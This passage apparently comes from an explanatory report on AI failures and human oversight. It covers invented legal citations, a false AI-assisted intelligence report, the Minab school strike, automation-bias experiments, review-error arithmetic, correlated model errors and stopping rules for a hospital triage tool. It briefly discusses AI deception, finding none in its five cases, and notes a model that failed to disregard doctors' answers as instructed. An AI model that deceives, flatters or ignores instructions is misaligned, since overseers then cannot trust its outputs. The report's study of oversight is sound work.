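That does not show that the tools are getting worse. The Stanford study of known weaknesses found that the newest models hardly ever invent references. More lawyers may be using AI, some with old or free tools, and opponents and judges may have become better at spotting the errors. A court may also rule months after the filing. The American share of 68% is weak evidence about American lawyers, because countries differ in how many decisions they publish and how openly their courts discuss AI use.

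Measuring how often a tool makes mistakes requires a test. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieved real documents before answering. The study used test questions on older products, so a firm would still have to run its own test. But the result shows that answers from specialised tools still need checking.

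Besides nonexistent cases, Charlotin's categories, as Pfefferkorn describes them, include false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases, and reliance on rulings a higher court has overturned. A paralegal who confirms only that each case name appears in a legal database would miss the other three.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the story public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

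Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to help write this up in the military's usual format, so colleagues received what looked like any other intelligence report.

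Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. The incident was a near miss, and one source told CNN that it "almost started a war".

The account relies on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that it is still unclear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, misread a product code or merged the records of two ships, and each error would need a different fix.

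The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Readers tend to ask where a rough chatbot answer came from, but a formatted report looks as if somebody has already checked its sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The remedy is to attach the original documents to the report and mark which statements a model produced.

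The rarity of such cargo was another reason to doubt the claim. Suppose one ship in 100,000 carries nuclear components, and a tool wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Among 100,000 ships, it would raise about 100 false alarms for one real case. The analyst may have had good reasons to suspect this ship, which would make a real case more likely. But a claim this unusual still needed confirmation from a separate source before anyone launched an aircraft.

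### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff select targets.

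The input seems to have been years out of date. Sources briefed on early findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target's coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school, Military Times reports. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV, citing US media, reports that the site had once been identified as military, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. According to CCTV, US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

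US officials also say that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

It is still not publicly known whether anyone verified the target. The pace would have made that difficult. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed two hours to recheck each target, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or more than 80 analysts working for the full 24 hours. Planners could have done some of this checking before the war, but the public record does not show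 how much they did.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, believes nothing, including the software, excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the military had neglected targeting as a career field for two decades.

The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress wanted the results. The Pentagon had still not released them when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. Some claims about the strike are therefore much better supported than others.

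| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| A strike hit the school and killed many children | Well established, with photographs of the rubble and funerals |
| The missile was American | Stated as fact by the Associated Press, but not publicly acknowledged by the US government as of 20 September |
| The target data was out of date | Reported by several news organisations, citing officials and people briefed on the inquiry |
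| Staff relied too much on Maven | Attributed to officials involved in an unreleased review |
| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence |

Headlines often leave out these distinctions. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) suggests an official finding against the software, but the article's summary describes an unreleased review that reportedly cited old intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff as well as reliance on Maven.

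Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. That may help if Maven can access the newer information, but it would not have found the 2019 note, which was in a disconnected system. A hospital faces the same problem if its triage tool reads a medicines list from 2019 while the current one is in the family doctor's records. The tool should show the date of every fact that affects its result, and the contract should name who is responsible for checking old facts.

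### What caused each failure

Most of the cases had more than one cause, and the table separates them.

| Case | Wrong output | Missing or stale context | Deception by the system | Pressure on the people checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debts that people did not owe | Main cause: no record of when people earned the money | Not shown | Claimants had to disprove the debt, often without old payslips |
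| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk scores that discriminated by nationality | Officials did not know the reasons for a score | Not shown | Main cause of the severe harm: political demands for tough action on fraud, and an all-or-nothing rule |
| *Mortazavi* | Main cause: a made-up case and false quotations | None reported | Not shown | None reported |
| Chinese ship | Main cause: a misidentified cargo | Readers could not see where the claim came from | Not shown | An apparent emergency, and a report that looked finished |
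| Minab | No malfunction established | Main cause, according to officials: old data and a note nobody saw | Not shown | Staff cuts and over 1,000 targets in a day |

None of the five cases shows deception by the system. Robodebt calculated debts by simple division. Nothing published about the Dutch model suggests that its training rewarded it for misleading officials. The invented precedent and the false cargo did mislead people, but nobody has reported that either was part of a pattern that served some other purpose. People misled each other in at least one case. The royal commission found that the Robodebt proposal was likely to mislead ministers about whether the scheme needed a new law.

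These five cases cannot show that deception by AI is rare. They are not a random sample of failures, and even if they were, finding no deception in five would be compatible with deception in up to 45% of all failures, at 95% confidence. Deception is also unlikely to be recorded. A patient whom a tool falsely reassures has no reason to complain unless something goes wrong, and an investigator who sees one false answer will usually call it an error. Telling deception from error would require rerunning the system with a different incentive, which few investigators do.

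The surveys of AI deception are therefore useful for deciding what to test next, but they are a poor guide to what is causing harm now. A hospital with a limited budget should first make sure that its data is current, that somebody compares outputs with the truth, and that staff have enough time to check. The high deception rates in DecepEval become much more relevant if the hospital has an agent report on its own work, which none of these five systems is known to have done.

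### Successes that no incident list includes

Incident databases record failures but not successes, which is a fair objection to them. Nobody files a report when a tool detects a cancer that a doctor would have missed. Someone who read only these databases might reject a system that makes fewer serious errors than the people it would assist.

Breast cancer screening in Sweden shows how large that gap can be. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images, two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026.

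| | AI support | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The share of cancers that screening missed fell from about 26% to about 20%, a statistically significant improvement, with no loss of specificity. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The fall in later cancers from 93 to 82 could be chance if taken alone, and some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so the percentages may overstate the benefit.

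An incident database could give a misleading picture of the same trial. If one of the 82 women sued over a missed cancer, her case could be recorded as an AI incident. Cases from the 93 women in the other group would not qualify, because no AI read their mammograms. The database would then show one failure for AI and none for usual care, although usual care missed more cancers.

The trial does not make the five failures less serious, and it did not cover benefit fraud or military targets. But unlike the lists, it had a comparison group, a count of every woman screened, and follow-up to find the cancers that both methods missed. A hospital can't run a trial of that size for every tool, but it can record more than complaints. It should log how many patients used the tablet, each time a nurse overruled it, and what turned out to be wrong with each patient. That log would show whether three missed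 emergencies came from 30 urgent patients, a miss rate of 10%, or from 3,000, a rate of 0.1%.

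## Designing the human check

The hospital plans to have a nurse approve every "can wait" result before the patient sees it. This protects patients only if the nurse notices enough of the wrong results and approves nearly all the correct ones. The hospital can measure both, and experiments give it good reason not to assume either.

### Why a person may catch little

Some of the early evidence on automation bias came from aviation research. In a 1999 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task. The students followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and they cross-checked less when the automation was present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also reports that people who saw a risk score alongside a pretrial case file were no more accurate in their decisions than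 people who saw only the file, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

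| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use. The size of the drop may therefore differ in practice.

Lack of time makes checking harder. The tablets produce about 860 "can wait" results a week. A nurse needs just under 5 hours to approve them at 20 seconds each, and about 72 hours at five minutes each. A hospital that budgets 5 hours a week is allowing about 20 seconds per result, whatever its policy calls the check.

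The nurse may also have nothing to check the result against. If the screen shows only what the patient typed, even a careful nurse can't tell from it that the man with the headache takes a blood thinner. Officers who received the polished report about the Chinese ship were in a similar position until somebody went back to the underlying intelligence.

Even doctors who are checking drafts for errors miss many of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

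Finally, people who rely on a tool may lose the skill they need to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes Polish clinics where doctors examined some patients' bowels with AI and others without it. After the clinics introduced AI, the share of examinations without AI that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI but, after adjustment for differences between patients, ended up about where they had started.

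Neither study randomised anyone, and three of the Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk, but we don't know how large it is. The hospital can guard against it with little effort by having every nurse work some shifts without the tablets.

### An AI that got worse in steps

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a good AI system starts to fail. Their paper, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

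The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that 90% were right for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, which gave the doctors another sign that something was wrong. Half of the doctors saw the AI's answer before they classified the sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Psychologists call this second approach cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they see the advice.

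The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means they accepted 42% of those answers. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it.

Forming a view before seeing the AI (cognitive forcing) did not help. In the last block, the doctors who did this scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI first. With 24 doctors in each group, that gap could be chance (a simple test gives *p* ≈ 0.09), so the trial doesn't show that cognitive forcing does harm. But it also doesn't support the common assumption that cognitive forcing solves the problem.

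The doctors' first answers help explain why. These did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so the doctors could still hear what they had heard at the start. But in the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones because they gave up right answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

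If that is right, a hospital that asks nurses for their view first should also make sure that view affects the decision. It could send every disagreement to a second nurse, so that the nurse who has just been contradicted does not have to settle it alone.

The trial used one isolated task in a laboratory, and the blocks always came in the same order. Real faults are usually less abrupt than a fall to 0%, which probably makes them harder to notice. Tired staff with other patients waiting are unlikely to do better than volunteers in a quiet room.

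### When outcomes seem to confirm the mistake

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether doctors learn from what happens to their patients. In the first, 105 doctors decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or weakly sensitive to a new drug. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

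The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

The doctors' own choices produced outcomes that appeared to support the labels. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, simply because fewer of the second group got the drug. To detect this, a doctor would have to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients.

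In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest, when the correct rating was 0.

The disease was invented and the doctors knew nothing else about the patients, so following the label was partly reasonable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the recoveries should at least have changed the doctors' ratings. A hospital should not rely on its staff's impressions of how well a tool is working. It can have a nurse fully assess a random sample of "can wait" patients regardless of the result, then have someone else do the counting.

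A warning may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students on a similar invented disease, found that warnings reduced the bias people adopted from an AI.

### When people and AI do better together

These experiments deliberately used a faulty AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, regardless of the AI's quality. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes results from different tasks comparable. But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

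The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

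Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The models used in the experiments are now outdated. But as AI overtakes people on more tasks, adding a person who can overrule it should make results worse more often, unless the human check also improves.

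A newer trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, tested whether doctors did better when a more helpful AI gave its opinion before or after them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and invited discussion. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after them and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87%.

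The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance, although doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Together with the heart-sound trial, this suggests that having the person judge before seeing the AI's answer is not generally more accurate.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received the doctor's answers along with the case, compared with 3% when it worked first. Everett and colleagues had told it to disregard the doctor's answers, but it sometimes failed to. As with sycophancy, the remedy is to withhold the nurse's view from the software, even if the nurse decides first.

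### The arithmetic of a review

For a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer can do two things to the error rate. Suppose an AI errs in 5 of 100 cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but also overturns a share *w* of the 95 right answers. The number of errors left is

5(1 − *c*) + 95*w*.

If *w* is 2%, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the 5 errors leaves 2 and adds 1.9, for a total of 3.9. A reviewer who corrects only 30% leaves 3.5 and adds 1.9, for a total of 5.4, which is worse than no review.

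More generally, if the AI errs in *e* of 100 cases, review reduces errors only when

*e* × *c* > (100 − *e*) × *w*.

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers overturn 2% of its right answers, they have to catch more than 38% of its errors to remove more errors than they add. The doctors who caught a quarter to a third of planted errors would fall short if they also overturned 2% of right answers. The condition becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves.

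| AI errors in 100 cases | Share of errors corrected (*c*) | Share of right answers overturned (*w*) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 2% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 30% | 2% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.9 |

If an AI errs in 1 of 100 cases, a reviewer who corrects every mistake but also overturns 2% of the right answers roughly doubles the number of errors. If the reviewer corrects 60% of the mistakes, review reduces errors only if they overturn less than about 0.6% of the right answers.

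The heart-sound trial shows that *w* can be large. In the first block, the AI alone would have made 10 errors in 100, and the doctors made about 18.5. The doctors must therefore have rejected at least 9% of the AI's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a miss at the hospital is worse than a false alarm. In the example from the start, 1,000 patients produced 860 "can wait" results, of which 5 were misses. Suppose a nurse reviews only those 860 results, catches 3 of the misses and wrongly upgrades 2% of the other 855 patients, or about 17. Total errors rise by 14. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, avoiding 3 misses makes up for 60 false alarms, and the review does much more good than harm. If a miss is only five times as bad, avoiding 3 makes up for only 15 false alarms, and the review does slightly more harm than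 good.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | How it would work at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Human first | The nurse records a decision, then sees the tablet's result and may change it |
| AI first | The nurse sees the tablet's result, then decides |
| AI only as a second reader | The nurse decides without the tablet, and a second nurse decides if the tablet disagrees |
| Review of uncertain cases only | The tablet decides when its confidence is high, and a nurse decides the rest |
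| Second model | Another model assesses each patient, and a nurse decides when the two models disagree |
| No AI | Nurses triage as before |

The main reasons to have nurses judge first are that it keeps them in practice and leaves a record of their initial judgments. From that record, the hospital can calculate how often the tablet led a nurse to correct a mistake and how often it led a nurse to make one. Having nurses go first may take somewhat longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors averaged 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, though this difference could be due to chance.

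AI first may be quicker, and it did at least as well as human first in both trials. It suits a tool that is clearly better than the staff, if the hospital has another way to notice when the tool fails. The mammogram experiment shows what can happen without one.

Using AI only as a second reader protects patients better when a miss could cause serious harm. If the software stops flagging anyone, patients still get the care they would have had without it. Suppose nurses alone are as accurate as the tool in the example and make different mistakes. They would send 860 patients to the waiting room, 5 of them urgent. The tool would flag 4 or 5 of the urgent patients and about 86 of the others, so a second nurse would reassess about 90 patients to find nearly all the misses. The main danger is that nurses become less careful because they know the tool is there.

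A fixed formula can also combine the two opinions, so no one has to back down. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, researchers averaged the AI's probability with a senior doctor's confidence. The combination was right in 98.1% of cases, compared with 96.8% for senior doctors alone and 97% for the AI alone, a gain of about one case on a test of 100.

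Reviewing only the uncertain cases can leave fewer errors than reviewing every case. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them are among the 100 cases where its confidence is low. A reviewer with *c* = 60% and *w* = 2% who checks all 1,000 leaves 39 errors. If the same reviewer checks only the 100 uncertain cases, about 33 errors remain, because the reviewer has far fewer right answers to overturn. The reviewer may also have time to check each case more carefully and so raise *c*.

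Sending low-confidence outputs to a human reviewer works only if the AI has low confidence when it is wrong. This method would have failed in the psychiatric triage test, where the chatbots were highly confident about every emergency they missed. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends on both the reviewer's competence and which outputs reach the reviewer.

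The hospital should therefore also check a random sample of the confident results. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar mix of reviews for US food assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing its flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised that number to 25.

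### A second model as the reviewer

A second model costs little and can check every case. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check the papers. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. This strongly supports using more than one system, although the study did not count false alarms.

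Models share more errors than independent reviewers would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while chance would predict a third. In a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the important measure is how often they fail on the same case.

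Suppose each of two models errs in 5 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25 of 100. If the second model is wrong in 40% of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 2 of 100, eight times as many, and nobody gets a warning about those. The models still disagree in about 6 of 100 cases, which gives a nurse a short and useful list to check, since half of them are errors by the first model.

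Running the same model again adds much less. If every pair of copies has an error correlation of *ρ*, then *n* copies are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

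Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Choosing models by how differently they respond can help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured these differences by compressing the answers of 38 models to see how much structure they shared. When groups of five models decided by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

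Second models are especially weak at detecting omissions. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions from the papers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in models that check clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested fixed the problem. By contrast, the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. A person should therefore check for missing facts, ideally by talking to the patient.

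Using no AI is the right choice when staff do better alone than with the tool, or when the hospital can't afford a check that works. It is also the baseline for judging the other designs. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together beat the AI alone, or they do at least as well as the person alone. A hospital should require the second before it uses a tool. If the person and the AI together also fail to beat the AI alone, the reviewer is adding errors, and the hospital should change the reviewer's task before it hires more reviewers.

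### When people ignore a good tool

People can also rely on AI too little, as in the UK trial of AI stethoscopes that found no significant increase in detection. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, report that the 96 practices with the devices diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the 109 without them (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

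The 972 clinicians who used a device recorded 12,725 examinations, about one a month each. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the devices or used them infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Kelshiker explains in Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that the device added steps to routine care and did not connect well with patients' electronic records.

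Among patients whom doctors did examine with the device, heart failure diagnoses were 2.33 times as common as among similar patients in the other practices. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) warns that this comparison is no longer randomised and that the researchers could link records for only about half of the people examined.

Even if the figure were right, the trial could hardly have detected the effect. The examinations covered fewer than 2% of registered patients. If those patients had average risk, multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the practices' total by only about 2.4%. The trial shows that handing out the device achieved little, but not what regular use would achieve. Regular use would produce false alarms, because two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in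 The Lancet*.

Doctors can also give an AI's answer too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a study of 227 radiologists. The AI ranked chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy. Access helped most when the doctor was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving doctors the rest and showing them the AI's answer only when they are unsure.

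People respond to errors they see, but perhaps not by the right amount. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. At the success rates they had seen, the chance was worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The bids may have been low partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, but they fell by much less than the tool's apparent value did. Errors on easy tasks did not discourage participants significantly more than errors on hard ones.

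A general instruction to "be careful with the AI" could therefore make things worse for staff who already ignore the AI. It is more useful to tell nurses which results to doubt, such as "can wait" for patients over 75, and to show them the counts behind that advice.

### Signs that the check is failing

An override rate near zero is the easiest sign to find. If a tool errs in 5 of 100 cases, a reviewer with *c* = 60% and *w* = 2% should overturn about 4.9 results in 100. Suppose the log shows 1 in 500, or 0.2 in 100. Even if every override was right, the reviewer corrected only 0.2 of the 5 errors, or 4%. The hospital needs a separate estimate of the tool's error rate for this calculation, because an override rate near zero is fine for a tool that is almost never wrong. A very high rate is also a warning, because nurses may have stopped taking the tool seriously.

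Time per case is another sign. If nurses approve results in six seconds when the medicines list alone takes 30 seconds to read, they aren't reading the list. The software can record how long each approval took and whether the nurse opened the patient's record. The hospital should use these figures to set workloads rather than to monitor individual nurses, because nurses who know they are being timed may leave the screen open for longer.

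Planted errors give the most direct evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends inserting known errors into the reviewers' work, measuring how many they catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. A nurse who always agreed with a tool that is 95% accurate would score 95% on an ordinary sample but would catch none of the planted errors.

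The test needs enough planted errors to be informative. If nurses catch 12 of 40, the true rate could be from about 17% to 47%, so it might still exceed the 38% they need in the earlier example. If they catch 60 of 200, the range is about 24% to 37%, and the check is failing. Some of the planted errors should be missing facts. Planted errors should also be rare among the normal results, because a nurse who finds one every few minutes will be more alert than usual. The hospital should use invented patients, so that an uncaught error can't delay anyone's care.

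Reviewers can introduce errors as well as correct them, so senior doctors should also judge a sample of overrides without knowing which answer came from the tool. The hospital can use their judgments to estimate *w*, then put both numbers into the formula to see whether the review reduces errors.

### Appeals, retests and a stopping rule

Some errors will get past any check, and the person affected may be the first to notice. A useful appeal goes to someone who can change the decision, has information the system lacked and forms a view before seeing the system's answer. At the hospital, the appeal could be a button on the tablet that reads "I want to speak to a nurse". A loan applicant needs the reasons for the refusal and a way to correct the facts behind it. The organisation should do most of the checking, which Robodebt left to the claimants.

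Applying elsewhere is a poor substitute for an appeal if other organisations use similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random.

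Appeals also reveal errors that staff missed, but the hospital can't treat them as a count, because falsely reassured patients rarely appeal.

After each model update, the hospital should retest the nurses and the tool together, as well as the tool alone. An update that cuts the tool's errors from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100 can turn a helpful review into a harmful one, even if the nurses work as before. The new version may also make errors that nurses find harder to spot. Similarly, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) says that in tests of how well people work with AI, part of a person's score may come from the AI alone, so testers have to measure that part again whenever the model changes.

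Finally, before the hospital starts using the tablets, it should decide what would make it stop. That decision is harder after months of use, when staff have reorganised their work around the tool and can easily explain away each bad week. The heart-sound trial also shows that doctors may not notice even a complete failure. Ten cases with known answers would have exposed the failure in that trial.

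Suppose the tool normally misses 10% of urgent patients. Each month, senior doctors review 50 patients who turned out to be urgent, and the hospital suspends the tool if it missed 10 or more of them.

| True miss rate | Chance that the rule suspends the tool in a given month |
|---|---|
| 10% (as expected) | 2% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 96% |

This rule would cause a false stop about once every three and a half years. It would catch a doubling of the miss rate within two months about 80% of the time. If that is too slow, the hospital can review more patients or accept more false stops. The hospital should also suspend the tool immediately after any death to which a wrong result may have contributed, and keep it suspended until somebody has established what happened.

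The rule should specify who can stop the tool and what evidence would justify restarting it. A senior nurse on a night shift should be able to stop it without calling the vendor. The hospital also needs enough triage staff to manage without the tablets. If it has cut those staff because the tablets worked well, the remaining staff will be afraid to switch the tablets off on a Saturday night.
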